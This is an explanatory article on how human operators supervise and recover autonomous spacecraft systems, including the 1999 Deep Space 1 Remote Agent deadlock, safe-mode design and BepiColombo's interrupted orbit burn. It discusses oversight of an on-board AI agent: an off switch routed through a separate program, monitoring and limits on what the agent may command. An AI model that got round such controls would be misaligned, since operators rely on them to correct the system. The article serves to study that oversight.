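# Human recovery from errors in autonomous systems: what space missions show about the limits of relying on operators

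## Operators, autonomy and the steps of a recovery

On-board software controls a spacecraft for most of its life. It points the antenna, charges the batteries, regulates temperature and carries out stored commands, while people supervise from Earth or, on a few missions, from inside the vehicle. When a part breaks or a program malfunctions, the mission may depend on whether those people can find and deal with the problem in time. Spaceflight has used this arrangement for more than sixty years, and designers of other autonomous systems rely on it too when they name a human supervisor as the backup.

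An operator is a person who is responsible for supervising an automated system and can command it. On most missions, the operators are the ground team of flight controllers and engineers on Earth. On crewed missions, the astronauts on board are also operators. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person commanding each one.

### Who operates a spacecraft

Uncrewed spacecraft are flown by teams rather than a single pilot. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives every mission its own flight control team, with specialists in orientation and orbit, power, temperature control and on-board computers. The team monitors the spacecraft day and night, according to ESA's *Taking control and staying in touch* (2019), and can call on other experts in navigation, software and ground stations.

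ESA divides the work of operating a spacecraft into separate jobs. A spacecraft controller sends the commands, following procedures that engineers wrote beforehand. The engineers know how each part of the vehicle works, and an on-board software engineer understands the flight code and corrects it if necessary. In an emergency, the person who first sees an odd reading may therefore need one colleague to explain it and another to rewrite the program.

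The International Space Station (ISS) takes far more people to run. In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues count over 80 experts in Mission Control, across 22 specialities and three shifts. They point out that ground teams have largely controlled every human spaceflight so far.

### Commands up, telemetry down

Operators learn a spacecraft's condition from its telemetry, the measurements and status reports it sends to Earth. The main on-board computer collects thousands of readings, such as voltages, temperatures and switch positions, and packs them for transmission. The radio path to Earth is called the downlink, and the path to the spacecraft is called the uplink.

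For distant missions NASA uses the Deep Space Network, which has antenna complexes in California, Spain and Australia. They are about 120 degrees apart around the globe, so one always has a given interplanetary spacecraft in view as the Earth turns. According to *Deep Space Network*, a chapter of NASA's spaceflight primer, the uplink carries commands and new flight software for the on-board computers to load. Operators could not repair a program after launch without being able to load new software. The spacecraft's data-handling system decodes each command and either executes it or routes it to the right subsystem, as ESA's *Telemetry & Telecommand* explains.

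Operators seldom steer spacecraft in real time. They write and uplink a sequence of commands covering a period of time, and the spacecraft executes many of them when its clock reaches a set count. According to NASA's *Onboard Systems*, another chapter of the primer, few missions have constant tracking, so the spacecraft stores telemetry and plays it back when an antenna is free. A contact gap is a period in which no ground station can communicate with the spacecraft. Because of signal delay, the time a radio signal takes to travel one way, the ground team also sees events only after they have happened, and its reply takes just as long to reach the spacecraft.

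### What the software decides for itself

Much on-board automation is simple. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of the motor that turns a solar panel. A sensor measures the current from the panel, and if the current drops, a controller changes the signal to the motor so that the panel turns back towards the Sun. This control loop runs without outside intervention. Baker and colleagues reserve the word autonomy for the layer above, which decides what to do and when. Any vacuum cleaner can clean a floor, for example, but the autonomous part of a robotic one replaces the person who decides where and when to clean. They treat the difference between automation and autonomy as a sliding scale.

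Fault protection is the on-board software and hardware that detect faults and respond without waiting for people. A spacecraft may run many fault-protection routines at once, and any of them can signal the central computer to put the spacecraft in safe mode, a protective state in which it stops non-essential activity, secures power and communication, and waits for commands. One routine, the command-loss timer, counts down from a preset value, such as a week, and resets whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software responds as if the receiver has failed and starts switching to backup hardware.

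How much a mission relies on onboard recovery routines depends on where it flies. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which passes through the Sun's outer atmosphere, cannot contact the ground during many of its closest approaches, so it has to detect and correct pointing errors and computer glitches on its own (Jones, Kubota and Smith, 2024).

### Four stages that automation can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over from a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. They separated the stages because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it can create new work in coordinating with the machine.

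Ordinary telemetry is an example of automated data gathering. The on-board computer samples the sensors, and during a fault it can stop sending science data and send more detailed engineering measurements instead.

Satellites usually send large batches of images to the ground for people and algorithms to sort (Nield, 2026, *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*). The satellite YAM-9 now does some of that sorting in orbit with NAVI-Orbital, a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the company Loft Orbital. NAVI-Orbital is built on a compact Google model that reads both text and images, and an operator can ask it in plain language to look for bridges or floods. According to 24 Канал's *Супутник уперше сам зрозумів, що бачить із космосу*, the system correctly classified 88.2% of 7,960 satellite images in tests on the ground, and had by then run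 only two sessions in orbit.

The clearest recent case of autonomy in choosing an action is on Mars. Human planners normally pick the Perseverance rover's waypoints, the fixed locations where it takes up new instructions. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, the AI model Claude picked them using the same images and data as the planners, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude also wrote the commands for a route of roughly 400 metres through a field of rocks, and the rover then drove it.

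The US Air Force Research Laboratory has also automated the stage of carrying out actions. Mediasat's *Військові США передали керування супутником штучному інтелекту просто на орбіті* (2026) reports that a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour in training, controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. The network also read the sensors and selected its own actions, so the experiment covers every stage, as real systems often do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, accept that models of this kind may describe operators there poorly. The stages are useful for describing what a machine does and what it leaves to people, but less useful for predicting how those people will perform.

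### Four things that can go wrong

In a draft handbook for its engineers, NASA (2015) defines a failure as the unacceptable performance of an intended function, and a fault as its physical or logical cause. For example, a jammed valve is a fault that can lead to a failure of cooling. Operators usually see the failure, or early signs of it, and have to work back to the fault. That search can end in four different places, depending on what went wrong.

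**Hardware** often wears out, jams or breaks. Lao (2024) counts 1,174 recorded anomalies in the electrical power systems of orbiting spacecraft, and solar arrays were the most frequent source.

Conventional software does what its programmers wrote, even when that is wrong for the situation. In December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, and the software mistook the vibration for touchdown and shut off the engines too high above the ground, according to NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions*. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024) collects 55 serious software incidents from 1962 to 2023, more than half of them on spacecraft. In 85% of them the software kept running and produced wrong output. This is harder for an operator to handle than a computer that has stopped, which a simple timer can catch, because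 a computer producing wrong output looks much like one that works. In 40% of the incidents, extra code could have prevented the problem, but it was missing, typically because nobody had foreseen the situation.

**An AI system**, one that plans, diagnoses or learns, can make errors even when its code has no defects, so an engineer looking for a bug may not find one. In ground tests, NAVI-Orbital misread about one image in eight while the program ran as designed. There is still little flight experience with such systems.

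Operators can send a wrong command to a spacecraft that is working properly. Erroneous commands ended the Viking 1 mission on Mars in 1982 and the Soviet Phobos 1 mission in 1988. In 2023, another shifted Voyager 2's antenna by two degrees and cut off communication for a time.

Estimates of how often people are to blame vary widely, mostly because analysts count different things. Prokop traces 11% of the 55 software incidents to operators' commands. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* reports that analysts at JPL reviewed 1,580 incident reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions and classed 38% of the errors as human. For satellites in geostationary orbit, Seradata's *Human error is usually the culprit behind most serious GEO satellite anomalies* attributes 2% of serious anomalies to control errors and 89% to human error "in some form", which includes design and quality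 control. Single cases can also be hard to classify. Prokop describes the loss of Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 as the result of an erroneous command, yet files it under code.

### The steps of a recovery

To recover a spacecraft, someone or something has to stop the damage, notice the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and check the result. This process is untidy in practice, as shown by a hardware failure on the ISS that Parisi and colleagues reconstructed from engineering records.

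On 11 December 2013 the pump in one of the station's cooling loops shut down automatically because the loop had become dangerously cold. The shutdown stopped the damage but put about half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Alarms made the problem easy to notice. Within minutes Mission Control began a procedure to restart the pump, while other controllers decided which equipment to move to backup cooling and which to switch off. Half an hour in, the team saw that the loop was still too cold, even though it had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling completely, so the valve was not responding correctly. The team had to start making decisions before anyone knew the cause, and checking the result of one action gave it the diagnosis it needed for the next. Over the following days the ground team tried several workarounds, which avoid a fault without removing it, before astronauts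 replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

If the fault had been in software, the lasting fix would have been a patch, a change to the faulty program. Before sending a patch or a risky command to the spacecraft, engineers can try it on a testbed, which is a copy or simulation of the spacecraft on Earth.

Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Fault Management Metrics*, put such a chain into numbers. They multiply the probability of success at each step, given that the steps before it succeeded. Take an invented case in which fault protection has already stopped the damage, and each of the remaining five steps (notice, diagnose, decide, act, check) succeeds 95% of the time:

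0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The recovery as a whole works 77% of the time, even though each step works at least 95% of the time.

A recovery can fail at any one step even if the others are sound. If no sensor covers the fault, nobody responds. If the evidence fits three components equally well and there is time to try only one, the chance of picking the right one is a third. A wrong pick can also take a healthy component out of use while the real failure spreads. Even a correct response fails if it arrives too late. Johnson and colleagues treat every recovery as a race between the response and the effects of the failure. The time available, called the recovery window, runs from the start of the fault until the loss can no longer be undone.

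The steps of a real recovery affect one another, so multiplying their separate success rates can give the wrong overall rate. A broken sensor can hide a fault, lead operators to the wrong diagnosis and then make an ineffective repair look successful. A team that notices a fault late has less time for every later step. Dependence can also make the overall success rate higher than multiplication predicts. If one bad sensor makes all five steps fail in one fault out of twenty, and nothing else ever goes wrong, each step succeeds 95% of the time and so does the whole recovery, whereas multiplying the five rates would give about 77%.

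If attempts are independent, a second try raises the chance of success from 77% to about 95%, but it doesn't help when the bad sensor is to blame, because the sensor will make that try fail too. Backup computers have the same weakness. Prokop warns that identical software on several machines can fail on all of them at once, and cites an experiment in which even separately written versions of a program failed together more often than chance would predict.

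### Why space is a useful example, and where it misleads

Space missions have long and unusually open records. The Aerospace Corporation, the source of Lao's data, keeps histories going back to Sputnik in 1957, and NASA publishes its list of incidents with sources. Distance also makes these missions useful for studying what operators can do. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to get there, and nobody can walk over to the machine and switch it off. Operators have to work through telemetry and commands alone.

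Commercial companies rarely disclose anomalies unless financial authorities require it or customers notice an outage, according to *Factors Affecting Spacecraft In-Orbit Anomalies Causing Insurance Losses*. Many operators care more about getting a satellite working again than about learning why it stopped, and the National Academies found that the vast majority of anomaly cases end with the cause "unknown". Lists of serious incidents also leave out most of the faults that were fixed quietly, so they show how recoveries succeed and fail but can't be used to work out a general success rate.

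Spacecraft operations teams are also unrepresentative. Few automated systems on Earth have dozens of specialists on call, and fewer still have operators whose job includes rehearsing emergencies. In ESA's training campaigns, simulation officers inject failures so that the team can practise its emergency procedures, and some missions get a further five to ten days of simulations before a later critical phase, according to Telespazio's *Spacecraft Simulations and Training*. Each team also looks after only one spacecraft, or a small group flying in close coordination, according to ESA's *About Operations*.

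Large satellite constellations are the exception. Halliwell (2026) argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that they are becoming harder for human operators to manage, and Wang (2025) notes in *Space AI* that constellations such as Starlink already rely increasingly on automated collision avoidance. On Earth, one operator often watches many machines, and the classic mission records are least useful for understanding that arrangement.

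## The Remote Agent: an AI system that stalled in flight in 1999

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe on 24 October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. They included an ion engine, which uses electric power to produce a weak but long-lasting thrust, and the Remote Agent, an AI system that could plan and command the spacecraft's activities by itself. In May 1999 the project gave the Remote Agent control for a planned two days. Within a day it stopped issuing commands while the engine was running. The ground team noticed in the morning and found the cause by late afternoon. Three days later the agent was in control again.

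The Remote Agent is the clearest case of people recovering an AI system in space, but the fault was ordinary. The agent's planning and hardware diagnosis both worked. The failure came from a few lines of conventional code that two parts of the software used to signal each other, so engineers had a bug to find.

### From goals to commands

Missions such as Cassini, which went to Saturn, needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) attributed the size of these crews mainly to the effort of responding to unusual events. They wanted operators to send goals instead of timed sequences of commands. On Deep Space 1 there were only two goals: do an hour of navigation work every day, and run the ion engine for at most twelve hours.

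*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the makers' report on the test, describes the agent's three main parts. The **planner** started from the goals and the spacecraft's current state, and added activities until the plan satisfied every rule in the planner's model of the spacecraft. For the navigation goal, the model required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids and scheduled a camera session. Another rule required the camera to point at the asteroid during the session, so the planner added a turn. A third rule prohibited taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. A finished plan held 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

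The **executive** carried out the plan by breaking each activity into smaller steps and then into single commands, which it sent to the ordinary flight software. To keep several activities going at once, it ran many threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor.

**Livingstone**, the diagnosis module, checked whether the commands had worked. When the executive switched on the camera, for example, Livingstone received a copy of the command and used its model to predict what the switch and current sensors should read. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of broken parts that would explain them, and then for the easiest way to restore the function, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed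 for the broken part.

### Levels of control and an off switch

The first prototype of the agent aimed at complete autonomy, but working with ground operators led the designers to change the design, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. The new design let operators command the spacecraft at any level of detail, from broad goals to single timed commands. Operators could also correct the agent's information, for instance by marking a sensor as faulty, and choose how closely to monitor the agent.

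Controllers could also disable the agent completely with a single command, which on-board fault protection could send too. Every message between the agent and the rest of the flight software passed through the RAX manager, a small conventional program that engineers had installed before launch. To shut the agent down, this program cut off the agent's communication and then stopped it, so the command did not depend on the agent working properly. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) calls this an important factor in convincing the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

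The off switch could not undo what the agent had already done. The makers saw two remaining dangers. The agent might use up memory, processor time or downlink capacity, or it might send improper commands. They tested the first by having the agent run a script that consumed those resources. For the second, they had engineers review the commands from rehearsals and ran automatic checks against the spacecraft's operating rules. They also set the agent to respond to faults slightly sooner than ordinary fault protection did. If the agent did not clear a fault in time, fault protection would terminate it and deal with the fault.

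### Twenty-nine hours in control

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, but on 6 May an anomaly sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode before the agent had started. Recovery took about a week, and the project wanted the third week to prepare for an asteroid flyby in July. With one week left, the team skipped a twelve-hour trial meant to build confidence and went straight to the two-day test.

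At 11:04 Pacific Daylight Time on Monday 17 May, a telemetry packet confirmed that the agent was running. Almost at once, the team was surprised by a graph showing that the planner was backtracking far more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under what they believed were identical conditions. The plan was correct, but the spacecraft and the testbed had different versions of a file listing asteroids, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror" of the objections that critics of autonomy raised.

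The team had also prepared a simulated failure in which false sensor readings made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. The agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on. It turned the spacecraft toward each asteroid, took the pictures, turned it again for thrusting and started the ion engine.

Around 07:00 on Tuesday, the team noticed that the agent had not commanded the engine to shut down. The spacecraft was healthy and most of the agent's software still seemed to be working. A simple check that the program was running would have found nothing wrong, and there was no broken hardware to trigger fault protection. The team noticed because it was expecting the command. Before the flight, the team had produced a file of predicted events so that specialists could be at their desks when the agent was due to act in their area.

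Telemetry helped the team quickly narrow down the problem. It averaged only ten bits per second, but it included a packet for each significant event and covered the messages between the agent's parts. The team could tell from this data that the agent had neither crashed nor abandoned its plan, and that the problem went beyond a single unsent command. The agent had stopped partway through the plan without reporting a failure. One display showed the plan's progress incorrectly whenever telemetry packets were missing, because its designers had built it for debugging on the ground.

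The operators did not immediately restart or change anything. Rayman (1999), Deep Space 1's chief mission engineer, wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that they first sent several commands to learn more about the agent's state, and that some of the replies helped explain the fault. The executive could still handle low-level commands even though its plan had stalled. Signals took over 13 and a half minutes to make the round trip because the spacecraft was 122 million kilometres away.

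The ground team halted the experiment at 16:10, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). By then the agent had been in control for about 29 hours and had met an estimated 70% of the test's objectives. Although the agent's executive had stalled, the engine stopped thrusting because the agent had issued a back-up shutdown command when it switched the engine on.

JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the agent much of the credit for the diagnosis and describes the software as able to diagnose "its own problems". The makers' technical report supports a more modest account, in which the agent supplied the evidence and people worked out what it meant. Livingstone's models covered hardware such as switches, sensors and thrusters, but not the executive's threads.

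### How two threads came to wait for each other

By late afternoon the team had traced the stall to a race condition, an error that appears only when separate threads run their steps in a particular order. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, a software verification group at NASA's Ames Research Center, had found the same kind of error two years earlier in another part of the executive. They describe both errors in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

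The 1997 error was in a background thread that looked for broken conditions. If a task needed the camera on, for instance, this thread compared that requirement with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. To save processor time it slept when nothing had changed. Each change sent a signal that would wake the thread and also added one to a counter, so that the thread could tell if a change had come while it was busy. The error needed three steps:

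1. The thread finishes its comparison and looks at the counter. The number is the same as before, so the thread is ready to sleep.
2. Before it can do so, the processor switches to another part of the program. The camera loses power, the counter goes up by one, and the signal goes out. The signal has no effect, because it can only wake a thread that is already asleep.
3. The processor returns to the first thread, which continues from where it left off. It has already checked the counter, so it goes to sleep.

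The camera is now off, but the task that needs it continues as if it were on. Any further change would wake the thread, so in this version the damage might be temporary.

In the code that stalled in flight, two threads took turns, and each needed a signal from the other to continue. The first thread checked its counter and found nothing new. Before it started waiting for a signal, the second thread sent one, which therefore had no effect, and then waited for a reply. The first thread then started waiting too, and it could not reply until the second thread signaled again. This is called a deadlock, and the two threads could not end it themselves, however long the operators waited.

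The usual fix is to place the check and the step that puts the thread to sleep in one critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. A signal can then arrive only before the check, in which case the check will detect it from the counter, or after the thread is asleep, in which case it will wake the thread. Havelund and colleagues had suggested this fix in 1997.

### Why testing missed the error

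The agent had gone through more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed, and about 3,000 runs on Earth in all, without a deadlock. The vulnerable moment between the check and the sleep was very short. Testers could choose the goals and the simulated faults, but not when the processor switched threads. That timing depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, so a testbed can run the same scenario many times without producing the order of steps that occurs in flight.

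Even a large number of clean runs leaves room for a rare fault. Suppose each run had a one in a thousand chance of a deadlock and the runs were independent. The chance of getting through all 3,000 without one would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the record could rule out a rate much above one in a thousand with reasonable confidence, but not a lower one. It also applied only to conditions on the ground.

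The developers focused their formal tests on the agent's models of the spacecraft and expected these tests to exercise the underlying programs incidentally. They tested the planner's timing thoroughly, because it might have to produce a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day test. The team identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. They found two new bugs and learned that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting moments, so they wrote a contingency procedure for that case. Only part of the executive had its timing checked as systematically before the flight, and that part did not include the code that later stalled.

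That check used a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of steps in a simplified version of the software, including orders that would almost never occur in a test. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues used one called SPIN to check some of the executive's core functions. It found five errors, including the sleeping-thread error, and the developers acknowledged that they would probably not have found them otherwise. Turning about 3,000 lines of the original program into a 500-line model took roughly twelve person-weeks, while a typical check ran in under 20 seconds.

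The group did not check the rest of the executive, because it was evaluating the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to validate the whole agent. After the 1997 study ended, programmers wrote the code that later stalled. They repeated a mistake that the project team already knew how to fix, and no one ran the checker on the new code.

After the stall, the group tested whether it could find the bug without being told where it was. It received the executive's source code on Friday 21 May, having heard that the failure involved two processes signalling to each other. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know what the first subgroup suspected, built a model of those lines, and on Sunday morning the model checker reported the deadlock. This is good evidence that a model checker could have caught the error before launch, although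 members of both subgroups noticed how much the code resembled the 1997 error, which helped them decide where to look.

### Flying again with the bug on board

The team wrote a patch soon after finding the cause. In about ten hours overnight, it also designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, and tested both on a testbed that ran the real flight software with simulated hardware. On Wednesday the project accepted the new scenario but rejected the patch, because one night of testing did not give it enough confidence in the change, so the agent that flew on Friday still contained the bug. *Very Remote Debugging*, a popular retelling, wrongly describes the team fixing the running code in space.

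The project had been moving for months towards refusing fixes, even for known faults. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change to the agent's code. Nayak and colleagues report that the board rejected 18 of 66 requests overall, and 6 of the last 10. Each fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and repeating those tests was slow. On one of the most realistic testbeds, the team ran only ten tests in four weeks. The board often left a bug alone and restricted the scenario so that the agent would not run into it.

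The same reasoning supported keeping the old code in May. The team understood the deadlock, had already recovered from it once, and prepared a procedure that would have saved most of the remaining objectives if it came back. A mistake in the patch could have caused a failure that nobody had prepared for, with only days left in the test window. The off switch would have limited the damage in either case, so keeping the old code protected the experiment more than the spacecraft.

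The decision to leave the code alone was better supported than the estimate of the risk. The project judged a second deadlock very unlikely based on experience with the ground testbeds, but those testbeds had not revealed the first. In flight, the agent had stalled once in about 20 hours. If stalls came at random at that rate, the chance of one in a six-hour run would be about 26%. One event is far too little to establish a rate, but it does not support "very low" either. The contingency procedure made the decision reasonable even if the estimate was wrong.

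### A lost message and a wrong belief

The second run began at 07:15 on Friday 21 May. The team simulated three more failures, and the agent handled all of them. It reactivated an electronics unit, recognised that a faulty reading came from a broken sensor rather than the device being measured, and switched to another way of steering when a thruster appeared stuck closed.

A real fault occurred as the agent began to start the ion engine. The engine carried out one of the preparatory commands correctly, but the message confirming this was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager. This made Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state wrong. Without the confirmation, the agent sent the engine no further commands and went on with the rest of its plan. Rayman notes that thrusting was the only planned activity that did not take place.

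The error did no harm, partly by luck. The engine was in a safe state, the agent stopped commanding it when a confirmation was missing, and Monday's thrusting had already met that test objective. A wrong estimate about an engine that was running, or one the mission needed at that moment, could have been much more serious.

The developers knew that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending each sensor value at regular intervals would have corrected the error, but they had left this out as beyond the scope of an experiment. Telemetry again helped them narrow the problem down, to a message that was either never sent or never received. They still had not found the cause when they published their report in 2000. The lost message was far less disruptive than the deadlock, but it gave engineers very little to examine, whereas they could read the faulty logic behind the deadlock.

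The project team declared that the experiment had met all its objectives, and Nayak and colleagues believed it had made NASA mission teams more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Ron Garret, who worked on the software, disagreed about its influence. In the talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called the experiment a technological success but a "political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

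### What made the recovery possible

Time was the operators' most important advantage. More than nine hours passed between the discovery of the missing command and the halt, and they could use those hours to ask questions because nothing on the spacecraft was getting worse. The asteroid flyby was still ten weeks away. Running the engine indefinitely would have had consequences, because the project had limited thrusting to about twelve hours to keep the spacecraft on course for the flyby, but the back-up command dealt with that risk.

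The agent's designers built their first prototype for a much harder situation, a simulated version of Cassini's arrival at Saturn. The spacecraft had to fire its engine within a fixed period while the planet blocked contact with Earth. A deadlock then could have caused the mission to fail, because operators could not have sent a question or a command until it was too late. The recovery of Deep Space 1 is therefore weak evidence that people could back up such a system on the missions that most need autonomy.

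Readable diagnostics helped engineers use the time well. Garret found the spacecraft's interactive prompt invaluable because it let a programmer send an expression for the running software to evaluate and get the result back. Together with the event-by-event telemetry, the prompt let engineers see what was happening inside the stalled program. They would have had much less information if the agent had reported only whether it was healthy.

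The people reading the diagnostics had written the software. They monitored the agent around the clock, while the regular operations team followed only the key events. Most operators could not have inferred from a stalled plan that the code was missing a critical section, and few missions could afford to keep an AI system's developers on shift for years. Knowledge was divided even among the developers, because separate groups had modelled the spacecraft for the planner, the executive and Livingstone. Anyone who wanted to know exactly how the agent commanded the camera had to ask three people.

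The agent's own planner helped speed up the second flight. The team had to supply new goals and test the scenario, but it did not have to write and check a full sequence of timed commands. Pandu Nayak, deputy manager of the agent's development at Ames, told JPL that a new plan would have taken the ground team days without on-board planning. This is a developer's estimate with no comparison to back it up, but it is plausible given that the new scenario was ready in about ten hours. The speed also depended on having the right people there. Bernard and colleagues call setting up the agent's goals a "black art" that only one or two members of the team could perform.

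## Safe mode: how a spacecraft protects itself until people can act

Deep Space 1's ground team had hours to investigate why the Remote Agent had stalled, but many faults leave much less time. A spacecraft whose solar panels have turned away from the Sun may have only a few hours of battery left, and its operators may be out of contact for most of that time. Safe mode gives them more time by stopping almost everything on the spacecraft, which is usually a good response but occasionally a very bad one.

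### From a bad reading to safe mode

A typical fault-protection routine starts with a monitor, a small program that compares a reading with a limit. For example, if the battery voltage falls below 24 volts, the monitor records a breach. A single breach seldom triggers a response, because electrical noise can produce a bad reading from a healthy battery. If the breach persists for a set number of readings, the software runs the response engineers assigned to that monitor before launch.

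The software often starts with a local response, such as resetting a device or switching to a backup sensor, while the rest of the mission carries on. If the breach continues, or if it threatens the power, temperature or orientation of the whole vehicle, the software puts the spacecraft in safe mode. It cancels the stored commands, switches off the instruments, turns the solar panels to the Sun and selects an antenna that can reach Earth without precise pointing. The spacecraft then waits for instructions from operators.

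Switching equipment off, which engineers call shedding load, can greatly lengthen the recovery window. A hypothetical spacecraft with 600 watt-hours in its battery and equipment that draws 150 watts would last four hours without sunlight. If the software cut the load to 30 watts, it would last twenty hours, which may be enough for the next ground station to come into view and for someone to read the telemetry.

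Fitz (2017), in *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management*, lists detection, diagnosis, prediction and prevention among the purposes of fault management software. Safe mode needs very little diagnosis. A low voltage may come from a dead battery cell, a jammed panel or a broken sensor, but turning the spacecraft to face the Sun and using less power helps in all three cases, and operators can work out the cause later.

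What counts as safe depends on where the spacecraft is. In the extreme environment that Jones and colleagues describe, Parker Solar Probe must keep its heat shield between its instruments and the Sun, because a turn that would be harmless near Earth could destroy it.

### How many bad readings to wait for

Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and noise pushes 1% of readings past the limit even though the hardware is healthy. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a monitor that reacted to every breach would produce

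86,400 × 0.01 = 864

false trips a day, and the spacecraft would get no work done. Now suppose the engineers require three breaches in a row. If the noise in each reading is independent of the last, the number falls to

86,400 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.09

a day, or about one false trip every twelve days. The price is two seconds' delay, because the third breach comes two seconds after the first.

One false trip every twelve days from a single monitor is still too many for a spacecraft with hundreds of them, because 200 such monitors would produce about 17 false trips a day. Requiring five breaches in a row would cut the total for all 200 to about one every nineteen months, with a delay of four seconds.

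These figures depend heavily on independence. Real noise often comes in bursts, for instance when a motor starts. If one false breach raises the chance of another a second later to 50%, the three-in-a-row rule lets through

86,400 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 216

false trips a day from a single monitor. A sensor that has stuck beyond its limit will satisfy any persistence rule, so engineers also compare it with a second sensor where they have one.

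The delay can also be longer than it looks. If a loose connection causes a breach in only half of the readings, the first breach comes after two seconds on average, but three in a row take 14 seconds and five in a row take 62. This extra delay hardly matters for a battery that drains over hours, but it matters a lot when a thruster has stuck open and is spinning the spacecraft. Each monitor therefore needs a setting that suits the speed of the damage.

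### When stopping is the wrong response

Safe mode works well during a long cruise, because a spacecraft that stops its activities keeps coasting along its path. A spacecraft that is landing, or braking to enter orbit, can't stop and try again an hour later. If it shuts off its engine because of a minor fault, it may crash or fly past the planet even though its systems still work.

Consider a hypothetical braking burn in which an alarm is genuine one time in five, continuing through a genuine fault destroys the spacecraft, and stopping for any reason makes it miss the planet. Continuing after an alarm would save the mission four times in five, and stopping would never save it. Even a fairly reliable alarm may not justify stopping if stopping also loses the mission.

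Designers therefore change the fault-protection rules for a critical manoeuvre. They can suspend monitors for faults that would do less harm than losing the manoeuvre, and require other faults to last longer before the software responds. They can switch on backup units beforehand, so that the software can switch to them in seconds. The computer can save its progress during the burn and resume from that point after a reset. Engineers call such a design fail-operational because the system keeps working through a fault, whereas a fail-safe design stops in a protected state.

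Engineers can also choose what ends the burn. A timer is simple, but if a thruster is weak, the timer will stop the burn before the spacecraft has slowed enough. Accelerometers can measure the change in speed and let a weak thruster run for longer, with a timer as a backup in case they are wrong.

All of this gives up some protection, because a suspended monitor can't detect a real fault and an operator may forget to switch it back on. Mission planners can reduce the need for these trade-offs by choosing a trajectory on which the spacecraft can survive an interrupted burn. A European mission had to depend on such a trajectory in November 2026.

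### BepiColombo's shortened burn

BepiColombo, a joint mission of ESA and the Japanese space agency JAXA, left Earth in October 2018 with two Mercury orbiters, ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter (MPO) and JAXA's Mio. They were stacked on a module that provided propulsion for the cruise. After that module separated on 3 September 2026, MPO had to steer the stack with its own thrusters. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) records that the first test of the main thrusters in this arrangement, on 24 September, lasted 8 minutes and 42 seconds. The burn to enter orbit was supposed to last 37 minutes.

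BepiColombo's thruster burn began at 18:24 UTC on 21 November, 635 kilometres above Mercury. The spacecraft had turned its antenna away from Earth to aim the thrusters, so the ground team expected no signal until the burn was over. The signal came back early, the first hint of trouble, according to Head Topics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*, a rewrite of CNN's reporting. The spacecraft was in safe mode. Its thrusters had run for only 28 minutes and made about 77% of the planned change in velocity.

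Safe mode had protected the spacecraft, but it couldn't finish the manoeuvre. Ignacio Tanco, who directs the mission's flight operations, recalled that the team did not know whether BepiColombo was in orbit or had flown past Mercury. They needed several hours of trajectory data to find out. At midnight UTC, 5 hours and 36 minutes after the burn began, flight dynamics manager Frank Budnik announced that Mercury had captured the spacecraft (Emily B, 2026, *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*).

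The operators could not have saved the burn itself. A signal's round trip took about 20 minutes, so even with an open radio link, a command to restart the thrusters would have arrived some 48 minutes after the burn began, when the spacecraft was well past its closest point to Mercury. Before the September separation, Tanco had said in The Straits Times' *Spacecraft bound for Mercury faces ‘tricky’ arrival* that at such distances the spacecraft has to check its own condition and act on it.

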